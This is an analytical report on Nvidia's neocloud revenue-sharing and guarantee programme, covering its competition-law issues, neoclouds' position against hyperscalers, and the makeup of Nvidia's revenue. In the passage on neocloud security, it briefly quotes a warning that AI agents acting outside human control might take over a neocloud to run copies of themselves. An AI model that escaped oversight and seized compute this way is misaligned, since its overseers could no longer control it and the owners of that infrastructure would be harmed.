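Some restrictions on customers may come from governments. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. The US government was tightening access to American chips through the cloud at the time. There is no evidence that this limit was part of the revenue-sharing programme, but a neocloud in the programme might have to follow both the limit and the programme's own conditions.

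### What a competition authority would have to show

Large companies can attach conditions to their support, and those conditions aren't illegal just because a partner dislikes them. The law differs between countries, but a competition authority would generally have to define a market, show that Nvidia has power in it, and show that the conditions harm competition. Nvidia could then argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. Nobody outside the deals has seen the contracts, so for now any legal analysis has to rely on the reported terms.

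US courts usually weigh the harms and benefits when a supplier limits whom its buyers may sell to. Australian law, which is relevant because Sharon AI is installing its GPUs there, treats some such limits as exclusive dealing but prohibits them only if they substantially lessen competition. Nvidia would have a decent defence in either country if the rule spread GPUs among more companies. An authority could reply that a simple cap would achieve this with less interference.

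Market power depends heavily on which products count as alternatives. A neocloud can buy GPUs from Nvidia or AMD, but it can't easily buy the chips that hyperscalers design for themselves. As an invented example, suppose Nvidia sold 80 of every 100 AI chips available to neoclouds, while hyperscalers made another 60 for their own use. Nvidia's share would be 80% if a competition authority left out the hyperscalers' chips and 50% if it included them. That choice could decide a case, because US courts usually look for a share well above half, often two-thirds or more, while EU law presumes dominance from about 50%.

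Nvidia's prices are also evidence of market power. The company reported a gross margin of 75% in August, meaning that it kept three-quarters of its revenue after the direct cost of its products. It expected to keep 72–73% in fiscal 2028, despite sharply rising memory costs, because it was raising its prices. A company with close competitors would find it hard to protect its margin this way. Nvidia would answer that the margin also has to pay for research, and that customers choose its products because they are better. Market power is legal in itself, so the authority would still need to show that Nvidia had misused it.

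### Do neoclouds have to use only Nvidia hardware?

Exclusive dealing usually means making buyers promise not to use a rival's products. Nvidia has published no such requirement for neoclouds in the revenue-sharing programme. The guarantee covers only Nvidia GPUs, but a neocloud could apparently still buy AMD GPUs for another project.

Nvidia did get a promise of this kind from OpenAI in a separate deal. OpenAI agreed to use only Nvidia equipment at its Ohio campus in return for the guarantee of up to $105 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Peddie quotes company commentary that mentions "limited exceptions" but doesn't explain them.

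| Arrangement | Condition on hardware | Condition on customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue sharing with neoclouds | None published for their other capacity | Approved customers only in some deals, according to the Journal's sources |
| Guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus | Nvidia only, with limited exceptions | OpenAI is the tenant |
| Limit on Chinese business at cloud partners | None reported | At least 51% of services to non-Chinese firms, according to the Financial Times |

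Even a secret exclusivity rule in the revenue-sharing programme would probably cover too little of the market to matter much in court. US courts often see little harm in exclusive deals that cover less than 30 or 40% of a market. Sharon AI's and Firmus's projects together would equal only about 5% of the 8 gigawatts that Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to have installed by the end of 2026. Other partners might raise that figure, but an authority worried about AMD's access to customers would do better to start with the Ohio campus, because its first stage is 4.25 gigawatts, nearly ten times the size of the two projects combined.

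Even without a rule against buying from AMD, the guarantee may draw neoclouds away from it. A neocloud with enough of its own money for only one project will choose the GPUs that come with a cheaper loan. But AMD has also offered to rent back unsold capacity, and competition law normally allows suppliers to compete by offering buyers better terms. The authority would have to show that AMD couldn't match Nvidia's offer, or that Nvidia was using it to drive AMD out.

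### Tying and unequal treatment

Tying means refusing to sell one product unless the buyer also takes another. To prove it, a competition authority would have to show that the two products are separate, that Nvidia had market power over the first, and that it forced buyers to take the second. A neocloud can buy Nvidia's GPUs without accepting the guarantee, so the public terms don't tie the guarantee to the GPUs. They do make the guarantee conditional on buying GPUs, but that would be a problem only if Nvidia had market power over credit guarantees. Banks and hyperscalers also offer guarantees, though seldom to small neoclouds.

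Tying would be a more serious concern if Nvidia delivered scarce GPUs sooner to neoclouds that agreed to share revenue. A neocloud might then accept the guarantee just to avoid a longer wait for GPUs. Nvidia could also require supported neoclouds to buy its networking equipment or its CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside GPUs. Nvidia has a strong incentive to sell complete systems. On the August call, Kress put its potential revenue from a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, whose wider range of products includes a new CPU. No public evidence shows that Nvidia has made either demand.

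Nvidia might also treat neoclouds unequally, since one with a guarantee can borrow more cheaply than a rival without one. EU law forbids a dominant company from putting some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage by giving them worse terms for equivalent transactions. But guaranteeing a neocloud with poor management or no data centre isn't equivalent to guaranteeing a well-run one, and Nvidia can reasonably refuse. The main US law on price discrimination covers goods rather than credit, and American companies are mostly free to choose whom they deal with.

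The startups are in a different position because they rent from the neocloud, not from Nvidia. They would have a stronger complaint if Nvidia regularly approved companies it had invested in and rejected similar ones, or rejected startups that also used AMD's GPUs. On the reported terms, such favoritism looks like the most serious risk to competition, but it would be hard to prove without Nvidia's records of whom it had approved and why.

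The Next Web attributed the pause to pressure from inside Nvidia and reported that no regulator had opened an inquiry into the programme by 28 August. No inquiry appears to have become public by early December either, though that doesn't rule one out, because authorities can ask for documents long before they announce anything.

### What became of the programme?

The programme continued after the reported pause. According to DoNews, Nvidia still had $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds at the end of its third quarter in late October and expected a revenue share in return. EconoTimes' October article *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) also described the arrangement as current, although it may have been based on what Nvidia had said in August.

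The total was $4 billion lower than in July, but Nvidia doesn't seem to have explained why. Other customers may have signed up for some of the capacity, or Nvidia could have cancelled some agreements, reduced others or signed new ones that partly replaced them. The fall therefore can't show how many deals Nvidia paused, if any.

Sharon AI's agreement seems to have survived, since the company was still counting all $4.88 billion of Nvidia's guarantee in November. It is less clear what happened to the Batam guarantee for Firmus, though the company was discussing a new investment from Nvidia in October, which suggests the two were still on good terms.

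Neither Nvidia nor its partners have said whether the paused deals resumed or whether the approval rule changed. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes Kress's statement in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" about whom it supported. She was talking about which neoclouds Nvidia would finance, not which customers those neoclouds could serve.

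Nvidia also has not announced that it folded the offer into another programme. The $500 billion financing platforms from August would be an obvious candidate, but they would help small neoclouds less. Any neocloud whose deal stalled in August would have found other borrowing much more expensive by late October.

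## Can the supported clouds compete with the hyperscalers?

A neocloud with Nvidia's backing can compete for startups that mainly want GPUs and bring their own software. It will have a harder time winning companies that want a complete cloud service. Nvidia's first two partners are also far too small to take much business from the hyperscalers. Neoclouds and hyperscalers also do a lot of business with each other.

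### What a customer gets

Both kinds of company rent out Nvidia GPUs, so a customer has to compare everything else.

| | Neocloud with Nvidia's backing | Hyperscaler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Negotiated; Sharon AI's ordinary five-year B300 contract works out at about $4.16 per GPU-hour | List prices, with discounts for large customers |
| Contract length | Up to the neocloud, though the programme aims at a year or less | From an hour to several years, if GPUs are available |
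| Delivery | From 2027 | From data centres already running, often after a wait |
| Location | Australia and Batam | Many countries, including Australia and Singapore |
| Storage, software and support | Varies a lot between companies | A wide range in the same account |

Price depends heavily on the length of the contract. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied price of a B300 at $10.85 per GPU-hour in late November, more than twice Sharon AI's five-year price. Comparable hyperscaler prices are harder to find. The $3.53 median for advertised H100s in October came from 36 listings by 34 providers, according to EconoTimes. Most of those providers must be smaller clouds, since there are only a few hyperscalers. Some customers offered Amazon $14 an hour for a B200 in the spring, but they were bidding for spare capacity during a shortage.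 These prices don't show whether smaller clouds or hyperscalers are generally cheaper.

A hyperscaler can offer short rentals without a guarantee because it can use the GPUs itself when a customer leaves. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said extra capacity had proved "extremely valuable" for products such as Reels, Meta's short-video service. A neocloud has no such product to use its idle GPUs, and Nvidia's backstop only partly makes up for that.

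Size doesn't guarantee quick delivery. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending by $5 billion because third-party capacity was delivered late. But hyperscalers at least have data centres running now. Location also gives the neoclouds little advantage, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have data centres in Australia and Singapore. Location matters mainly to customers that want their data centre to be locally owned as well as nearby.

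Hyperscalers differ most from neoclouds in the services they offer alongside GPUs. A company that already uses Amazon can keep its files, databases and access controls in the same place as the GPUs it rents. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its core services, such as storage and networking. Amazon could therefore accept a thin profit on GPUs and make more on these other services, whereas a neocloud has little besides GPUs to sell.

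The cost of moving data to a neocloud should not be much of an obstacle for large customers. At an illustrative five cents a gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes would cost $50,000, while renting 1,000 GPUs for a year at $6.75 per GPU-hour costs about $59 million. Moving data is a bigger problem for a business whose AI product has to query a database on another cloud thousands of times a minute.

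Neoclouds also vary in quality. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) tested networking, storage, monitoring and support for *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's ratings of GPU clouds, and found some companies' clusters frustrating to use. They were particularly critical of security. They quote Ilya Sutskever, a well-known AI researcher and neocloud customer, who wrote in September that "neoclouds have limited cybersecurity" and that AI agents acting outside human control might take one over to run more copies of themselves. A hospital or bank would want these security concerns addressed before using a neocloud.

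Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI are easier customers for a neocloud to win. They already have their own software for running models, so they can do without much of what a hyperscaler would add. They still need reliable machines and decent security.

### The hyperscalers' cheaper money

Nvidia's credit brings a neocloud's interest rate closer to a hyperscaler's, but the revenue share can cost much more than the interest the credit saves. Suppose a GPU and its equipment cost $60,000, the owner borrows $45,000 of that, and a neocloud backed by Nvidia pays 7% interest. That rate is within the range Nishball and colleagues expected.

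| Borrower | Interest rate | First-year interest per GPU-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, five-year bonds, July 2026 | About 5% | $0.26 |
| Neocloud with Nvidia's backing | 7% (assumed) | $0.36 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured, July 2026 | About 10% | $0.51 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured, October 2026 | About 15% | $0.77 |

At July's rates, Nvidia's backing would save the neocloud 15 cents per GPU-hour, but the neocloud would still pay 10 cents more than Meta. If it charged a rent of $6.75 and the backstop price were $3.68, Nvidia's 40% share of the difference would be $1.23, about eight times the saving. Even against CoreWeave's October rate, the saving would be only 41 cents. Nvidia's share would drop to 15 cents only if the neocloud's rent fell to about $4.07.

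A hyperscaler doesn't pay that share, so it could charge $5.52 an hour, 18% less than the neocloud, and keep the same amount. It has little reason to do so in a shortage, and a neocloud can still undercut it by accepting a smaller profit. But in a price war, the hyperscaler could sustain low prices for longer. A neocloud that can't get a loan without Nvidia has to accept that disadvantage.

Hyperscalers have lost some of their other financial advantage, the ability to pay for data centres out of their own income. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion left after capital spending over the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They will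 have to borrow more, but lenders still consider them far safer than a neocloud.

### When a hyperscaler is the tenant

Hyperscalers are also some of the neoclouds' best customers. By July, Meta had agreed to pay neoclouds roughly $48 billion for GPU capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*. It kept buying after that. On the July call, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was asked why the company was renting GPUs while other companies were offering to rent GPUs from it. He said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand".

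Google has rented capacity on about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX disclosed the contract in a regulatory filing on 5 June. The contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google* (2026). Google called it "bridge capacity" for a service that lets businesses run AI agents.

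The often-quoted total of $30 billion is less certain. Google could cancel if SpaceX failed to deliver by 30 September, after a one-month grace period, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Neither company seems to have said whether SpaceX met the deadline. Constellation Research says that after 31 December either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. If either did so at the first opportunity, Google would pay for about six months, or $5.5 billion.

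The monthly fee works out to about $11.46 per GPU-hour if the GPUs run all the time. That is far more than the $6.75 for a one-year GB300 rental in July, though SpaceX's fee may include other services. Google also owned about 5% of SpaceX, which was about to go public, so Google stood to gain from a contract that made SpaceX look more valuable. Even so, Google, a hyperscaler with a huge budget, was short enough of GPUs to pay a competitor for them.

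The AI developer Anthropic rents even more GPUs from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month. Fortune (2026) puts the number at roughly 325,000, which would make the price about $5.27 per GPU-hour. Constellation Research puts it at more than 222,000, which would make the price less than $7.71.

SpaceX is not a small neocloud, so Sharon AI may not be able to win contracts like these. But they show that a large company will rent from almost anyone with enough working GPUs. A hyperscaler could therefore be the easiest customer for a supported neocloud to find, although renting to one would defeat the purpose of the programme.

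### What if Meta becomes a landlord?

On 1 July, the day Nvidia announced its offer, Bloomberg reported that Meta was planning its own cloud business. Griffin and Wagner, in *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute*, wrote that it would sell computing power and access to AI models. Meta's shares rose 8.8% that day, while CoreWeave's fell 13.9% and Nebius's 17%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026). Neocloud investors were evidently more worried about a new competitor than encouraged by Nvidia's credit.

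Zuckerberg confirmed on 9 July that Meta was exploring the idea, which he said "makes sense". Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, points out that Meta has never run a cloud business and that renting out computing would earn lower margins than the company is used to.

Some investors concluded that Meta had bought more GPUs than it needed. On the July call, however, Zuckerberg said that other companies were offering "a significant premium over what we paid" for Meta's computing capacity, but that it would be foolish to sell it all for a short-term profit. He expected to earn much more by using the GPUs to run Meta's own AI products. Meta had an obvious interest in saying this, but it was also still renting capacity from others, which suggests that it didn't have a large surplus.

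By October Meta had another use for its GPUs, a new personal agent called Muse, which it told investors was "very compute-intensive to run". It hoped to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but it may have little computing capacity to rent out until then. But Meta's spending gives it a reason to seek rental income. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that its free cash flow was negative by $2.1 billion in the third quarter.

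Meta wouldn't have to rent out much to affect smaller companies. A tenth of its planned capital spending for 2026 would buy about $14 billion of GPUs and equipment, slightly more than all the GPUs planned by Sharon AI and Firmus would cost at $60,000 each.

Meta would compete with neoclouds for customers and might also stop renting from them. If it did, neoclouds that borrowed against Meta's contracts would lose the customer their lenders trust most when those contracts ended. A neocloud backed by Nvidia is in a better position because its loan depends on Nvidia rather than Meta.

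A supported neocloud would also lose less from a price cut. If competition reduced one-year rents from $6.75 to $5.00, a neocloud without a backstop would lose 26% of its revenue per GPU-hour. On the same terms as before, a supported neocloud's revenue would fall 19%, from $5.52 to $4.47, and Nvidia would absorb the rest of the price cut. The neocloud would still have to repay the same loan.

New large sellers might not compete for small customers for a while. SpaceX's two known contracts are each for more than 100,000 GPUs, and finding 200 startups that want 500 each takes a sales team that SpaceX may not want to hire. But if Google and SpaceX ended their contract at the first opportunity, SpaceX would need a new customer for 110,000 GPUs around the end of March 2027, in the same half-year that Sharon AI plans to install 40,000 of its own.

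### Six days of spending

The four largest hyperscalers expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026. Amazon forecast $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez's total of up to $828 billion uses the top of each range and adds up to $88 billion for SpaceX.

At the assumed $60,000 each, Sharon AI's and Firmus's 210,000 GPUs would cost about 1.7% of what the four companies planned to spend in that one year. That share will probably shrink, because the partners' deliveries run through 2028 and Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

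This comparison is slightly unfair, because capital spending includes buildings and, at Amazon, much that is unrelated to AI. Servers and networking made up about 65% of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter. If that share held for all four companies' capital spending, they would buy about $475 billion of such equipment in 2026, some of it containing chips they designed. The two partners' GPUs would still come to less than 3% of that.

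The hyperscalers don't appear to have published a full count of the Nvidia GPUs they bought in 2026, but Jander notes that earlier in the year Meta planned to buy "millions". Two million would be more than nine times what both partners have planned.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases and energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds were $32 billion in October, about 1% of that. Nvidia's backing could make a neocloud important to a few hundred startups, or in one region, with little effect on the hyperscalers' sales.

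### Why doesn't Nvidia run its own cloud?

In 2023, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang introduced DGX Cloud, a service that rented Nvidia computing to businesses under Nvidia's name. This put Nvidia in competition with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which buy its GPUs.

Around the end of 2025 Nvidia moved DGX Cloud into its engineering and operations business and began using it mainly for internal work on open AI models, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition*, which relays a report by The Information. Sources inside Nvidia said the service had struggled to attract customers. Some also thought Huang had been reluctant to expand it because he feared losing the big cloud companies' business. Nvidia replied that DGX Cloud had always been a pilot project for learning how to build better systems for its partners.

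Backing neoclouds avoids much of that conflict. The neocloud finds the customers, puts its own name on the service and runs the machines. Nvidia still gets what its July post called "a recurring, usage-linked earnings stream", as it would from running its own cloud. It can also help new competitors to the hyperscalers without bidding against its largest customers for contracts.

This is a plausible reading of Nvidia's motives, but the evidence for it is thin. The account of Huang's fears comes from unnamed people, and a service that few customers wanted might have closed anyway. Nvidia also announced its support for neoclouds publicly, where Amazon could see it. The Next Web wrote that the hyperscalers "were never the target", and they may not have minded the programme, since it was for companies that couldn't pay for GPUs on their own.

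Neoclouds reportedly need Nvidia's approval for their customers, which makes the arrangement look more like an Nvidia cloud business run through other companies. A serious shortage of customers would have the same effect. Nvidia would then be paying for GPUs in its partners' data centres, and it might want to rent out any that its own researchers couldn't use, if its contracts allowed that.

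## Does the offer make Nvidia less dependent on a few large buyers?

The offer hadn't measurably reduced Nvidia's dependence on the hyperscalers by the quarter ending in October 2026. Other customers supplied 44% of its data-centre revenue that quarter, but they had already supplied 43% in the quarter ending in April 2025, more than a year before the offer. Some of the GPUs they bought also served hyperscalers or a few large AI labs.

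### Customers that make their own chips

Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in the quarter to October, according to Tunguz. If they had cut their orders by 10%, Nvidia's other data-centre customers would have had to buy 13% more to make up for it.

The four largest hyperscalers all design AI chips. Google has used its tensor processing units (TPUs) since 2015. It trains and runs its own models on them and rents them to other companies, including Anthropic, which in October 2025 announced plans to use up to a million. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips, and Anthropic is a major customer for those too. Microsoft and Meta started later. In January 2026, Microsoft introduced Maia 200, an inference chip mainly for its own services. Meta originally built its MTIA chips to choose which posts and ads to show people.

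Nvidia's 75% gross margin gives hyperscalers a good reason to keep developing their own chips. A hyperscaler with its own chip avoids some of that markup, although it has to pay for the design and the software. Even if the chip doesn't replace many GPUs, Nvidia may offer the hyperscaler a better price because it could plausibly go elsewhere. A neocloud with a few thousand GPUs doesn't have that leverage.

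On Nvidia's August call, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that many custom chips handle only inference, for one cloud or one service, while Nvidia's systems can do every stage of AI work in any cloud. That is a fair description of some, but Google and Amazon's customers also train models on TPUs and Trainium.

The hyperscalers are still buying from Nvidia. They spent 71% more in the quarter to October than a year earlier, and in August Amazon agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Nvidia also couldn't make enough GPUs to meet demand, so if a hyperscaler had turned some down, Nvidia could have sold many of them to someone else. Having more buyers would help Nvidia most once the shortage ends.

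### The sales split in 2026

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue between hyperscalers and "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", which covers everyone else, including neoclouds, companies with their own data centres, and national AI projects. The October figures below come from Tunguz and the earlier ones come from Nvidia's July-quarter filing, in some cases by subtraction.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other customers | Other customers' share | Their share a year earlier |
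| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 42.8% | 43.1% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45.3% | 41.2% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44.1% | About 31% |

The 31% is an estimate from the growth rates Nvidia reported. The other customers' share has hardly changed since the first half of 2025. The estimate makes the change over the year to October look dramatic because October 2025 was an unusually weak quarter for them.

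In the quarter to July, hyperscalers bought 13% more than in the previous quarter and other customers bought 25% more. Tunguz (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* that neoclouds had contributed most of the growth in data-centre revenue for the first time. The other customers accounted for $8.1 billion of the $13.8 billion increase, but they include carmakers, banks and governments as well as neoclouds.

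Nvidia expected these customers to lead growth again in the quarter to October and hyperscalers to speed up only later. Instead, hyperscalers bought 23% more than in the previous quarter, and the other customers bought 18% more. Hyperscalers accounted for $11.4 billion of the $18.6 billion increase.

The other customers spent $7.2 billion more than in the previous quarter, and their share fell slightly only because hyperscalers increased their spending faster. Tunguz connected the fall with Nvidia's tighter financing terms, but the quarter ended on 25 October, more than three weeks before Kress told investors that Nvidia would be selective. His argument that squeezing neoclouds gives bargaining power back to the hyperscalers still makes sense.

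Analysts had expected a more even split in July. S&P Global (2026) found that hyperscaler revenue beat forecasts by 11.7%, while revenue from the other customers missed them by 4.1%. Those forecasts imply that the other customers would supply about 49% of the total.

Some of that miss may have come from a change in how Nvidia groups its customers. During the July quarter, Nvidia moved an unnamed company into the hyperscaler group because that company's business model had changed. Nvidia adjusted its earlier figures to match, so the table is consistent, but analysts may have based their forecasts on the old grouping. The move did not change how much Nvidia depends on that company.

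### The customers Nvidia has to disclose

US companies must disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10% of revenue, though they don't have to name it. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had two such customers in the July 2024 quarter, at 14% and 11% of revenue, and two a year later, at 23% and 16%. In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia disclosed only one, at 16%.

That large apparent improvement depends on which months are counted. Over the first half of the same financial year, three customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. At least two of them must have been below 10% in the July quarter, or Nvidia would have had to disclose them for that quarter too. To reach their half-year totals, those two must have made up at least about a fifth and a sixth of revenue in the April quarter. The largest customers' purchases therefore seem to vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

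Nvidia counts only direct customers here, meaning companies that buy from Nvidia itself. Many of these are manufacturers or distributors that build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them on. Nvidia lists neoclouds among its indirect customers, which buy through these companies. Hyperscalers can be direct or indirect customers. The 16% customer could be a hyperscaler or a manufacturer selling to dozens of neoclouds. A hyperscaler that splits its orders between Nvidia and two manufacturers might not appear in this count.

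The apparent improvement may partly reflect some American hyperscalers buying more through Taiwanese server manufacturers and less directly from Nvidia. Direct customers based in Taiwan bought $27 billion from Nvidia in the July quarter, up from $12 billion in the April quarter, while sales to US-based direct customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the previous financial year estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers was for end customers in the US and Europe.

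Nvidia's unpaid bills were also concentrated among a few customers. Five direct customers owed 70% of the total at the end of July, while the three largest had owed 56% in January. Longer payment terms for some big buyers may partly explain this.

### Sales that came before the offer

Nvidia announced its offer on 1 July, and the July quarter ended on 26 July. The 25% jump in sales to other customers that quarter therefore came mostly from GPUs they had ordered before the offer was public.

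Sharon AI and Firmus weren't due to start running their supported GPUs until 2027, and Nvidia had no payments due under its neocloud agreements before 1 February 2027, when its next financial year begins. Nvidia records the hardware sale before the GPUs start earning rent, so a few deliveries for these projects could have counted towards the October quarter.

Even a large early delivery would have had little effect. If Nvidia had delivered all 40,000 of Sharon AI's supported GPUs by October, at an illustrative $60,000 each, that $2.4 billion would have raised the other customers' share from 42.9% to 44.1%.

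Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to grow from about 3 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. They were paying for that growth without the offer, through means such as loans backed by contracts with hyperscalers. The offer may have encouraged some neoclouds to order sooner, but that effect can't be separated from the general rush for GPUs in Nvidia's sales figures.

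The offer's effect should first become visible in 2027, but it will probably be small. Nvidia had $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds in October. If the other commitments have the same ratio of guarantee to equipment as Sharon AI's, the $32 billion would support about $16 billion of equipment purchases. Nvidia's forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion in the financial year ending in January 2028. Even if all these purchases fell in that year, they would be about 2% of revenue. Amazon's order for 2 million GPUs is nearly ten times what Sharon AI and Firmus plan to buy together.

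### Who uses the GPUs in the end?

Nvidia splits its sales by who buys the GPUs, but neoclouds rent many of theirs to hyperscalers. Kress said the other group grew in the July quarter partly because hyperscalers bought capacity from neoclouds. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much of the growth came from those purchases. For example, if hyperscalers rented a quarter of the GPUs that the other group bought in the October quarter, they would be using 67% of that quarter's GPUs, though they bought only 56%.

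Selling through neoclouds still gives Nvidia some bargaining power, but it doesn't add a new source of demand. If Meta rents from ten neoclouds, Nvidia can negotiate more easily because none of the ten can threaten to switch to a chip of its own. If Meta then decides it needs fewer GPUs and lets its contracts end, those neoclouds will have less reason to buy more.

The split can also mislead by overstating Nvidia's dependence on hyperscalers. They rent some of their GPUs to startups and ordinary businesses, so some of what Nvidia earns from them comes indirectly from thousands of smaller customers. However, the hyperscalers choose which chips to install. Amazon, for example, can offer a startup a lower price on its own Trainium chips and buy fewer GPUs next time.

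Large AI labs make the boundary even less clear. OpenAI has rented GPUs from both Microsoft and CoreWeave. Its demand adds to Nvidia's hyperscaler sales when it rents from Microsoft and to Nvidia's other sales when it rents from CoreWeave.

Nvidia could come to depend on these labs as another small group of customers. On the NVIDIA call, Kress said that labs needing help from Nvidia's own finances would bring in roughly a quarter of its business in the following year. That share would be about $185 billion on current forecasts. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments alone come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. Kress put potential revenue at $25–40 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's last two generations, which would make OpenAI's commitments worth $300–480 billion over several years.

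Some frontier labs are also designing chips, so Tunguz's statement that neoclouds and frontier labs "build no competing chips" is broadly true only of neoclouds. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing chips, and that OpenAI claimed its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell. Huang replied that the labs would still want Nvidia's systems because these can run anywhere in the world. Even if he is right, a lab with its own chip could negotiate with Nvidia much as Google does.

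Neoclouds that rely on Nvidia's guarantee are new buyers, but not fully independent ones. Nvidia can record the sale of GPUs to Sharon AI before any startup has agreed to rent them. If none does, Nvidia will have to rent some of them back. The sale represents new demand only to the extent that customers other than Nvidia rent the GPUs.

### Nvidia's evidence for a second market

Kress told investors in August that customers other than hyperscalers would make up "roughly half" of the data-centre business. Their share was already 45%. Huang said this part of the market could eventually become larger than Nvidia's existing cloud business.

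Part of their case was that AI startups have a lot of money to spend. Venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and Kress said about 70% of such funding goes on computing. Nearly 20 startups and software companies had annualised revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 at the end of 2025.

The revenue figures are better evidence than the funding, because they show that customers are paying for AI products. But one of the companies Kress named, the coding tool Cursor, belongs to SpaceX, which is itself a large buyer of GPUs. The funding total doesn't show how many independent buyers there are, since a few labs can raise enormous sums. Some of the funding may also be Nvidia's own money. Nvidia added $31 billion of stakes in private companies in the six months to July. If all of that went to AI startups, it would make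 up almost 8% of the $400 billion.

Sales to companies that run GPUs on their own premises are easier to count as a separate market. Over the previous 12 months, Nvidia had sold $8 billion of equipment to the car industry and $7 billion to financial services, manufacturing and health care combined. Kress mentioned the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, which use GPUs for their own research. Companies like these buy for their own reasons, and Nvidia doesn't need a neocloud to find them. But the $15 billion is fairly small compared with the $72.5 billion that Nvidia's non-hyperscaler customers spent in just the first half of the financial year.

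National and regional projects may be the most promising source of new buyers. Nvidia sells to them mainly through regional neoclouds, and its revenue from them rose 35% in the July quarter and more than tripled over the year. Kress argued that a government can give land and power to a local cloud "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler". That is a good reason to think some of this spending wouldn't otherwise have gone to Amazon or Google. She mentioned companies in Armenia, India, Malaysia and several other countries, but didn't give a dollar total.

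This is also where the July offer could help most. A regional neocloud may have land, electricity and local customers but no hyperscaler contract to show a bank. Firmus was one of Kress's examples. If startups and businesses in South-East Asia rent most of Firmus's Batam campus, Nvidia will have gained customers that the hyperscalers might never have served.

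## What happens to the clouds and to Nvidia if demand for GPUs falls?

A fall in demand would hurt the neoclouds' shareholders first. Lenders would lose money if Nvidia's guarantee covered too few of a neocloud's GPUs, or if the neocloud couldn't keep them running. Nvidia could afford to keep its promises to neoclouds, but it would lose far more from selling fewer GPUs.

### From lower rents to missed loan payments

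Existing contracts delay the effect of lower rental prices. A startup that signed for a year at $6.75 per GPU-hour owes that price until the year ends, even if new customers pay half as much. A neocloud with only one-year contracts would be earning the lower price on all its GPUs within 12 months. Five-year contracts like Sharon AI's delay the drop for longer, but only if the customers can keep paying. A startup that pays $4.16 an hour while its competitors pay $1.50 will ask for a lower price, and the neocloud may have to agree if the startup is running out of money.

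If demand for GPUs falls, Nvidia's revenue share shrinks first, so Nvidia absorbs part of the lost revenue. Once rents drop below the backstop price, the neocloud can rent its guaranteed GPUs to Nvidia at that price, but it has to accept the market price for the rest.

Suppose a neocloud has 40,000 GPUs and an average backstop price of $2.36 per GPU-hour, as in Nishball and colleagues' example. Running the GPUs costs an assumed $0.60 per GPU-hour, which leaves $1.76. If the bank sized the loan so that this $1.76 was 1.3 times the loan payments, the payments would be about $1.35 per GPU-hour. The neocloud would then need about $1.95 per GPU-hour to cover its running costs and loan payments. Nvidia hasn't disclosed its actual backstop prices, so this is only an illustration.

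| GPUs Nvidia guarantees | The other GPUs | Average revenue per GPU-hour | Yearly result after running costs and loan payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | – | $2.36 | About $140 million left |
| 60% | Rented at $1.50 | $2.02 | About $20 million left |
| 60% | Idle | $1.42 | About $190 million short |
| None | Rented at $1.50 | $1.50 | About $160 million short |

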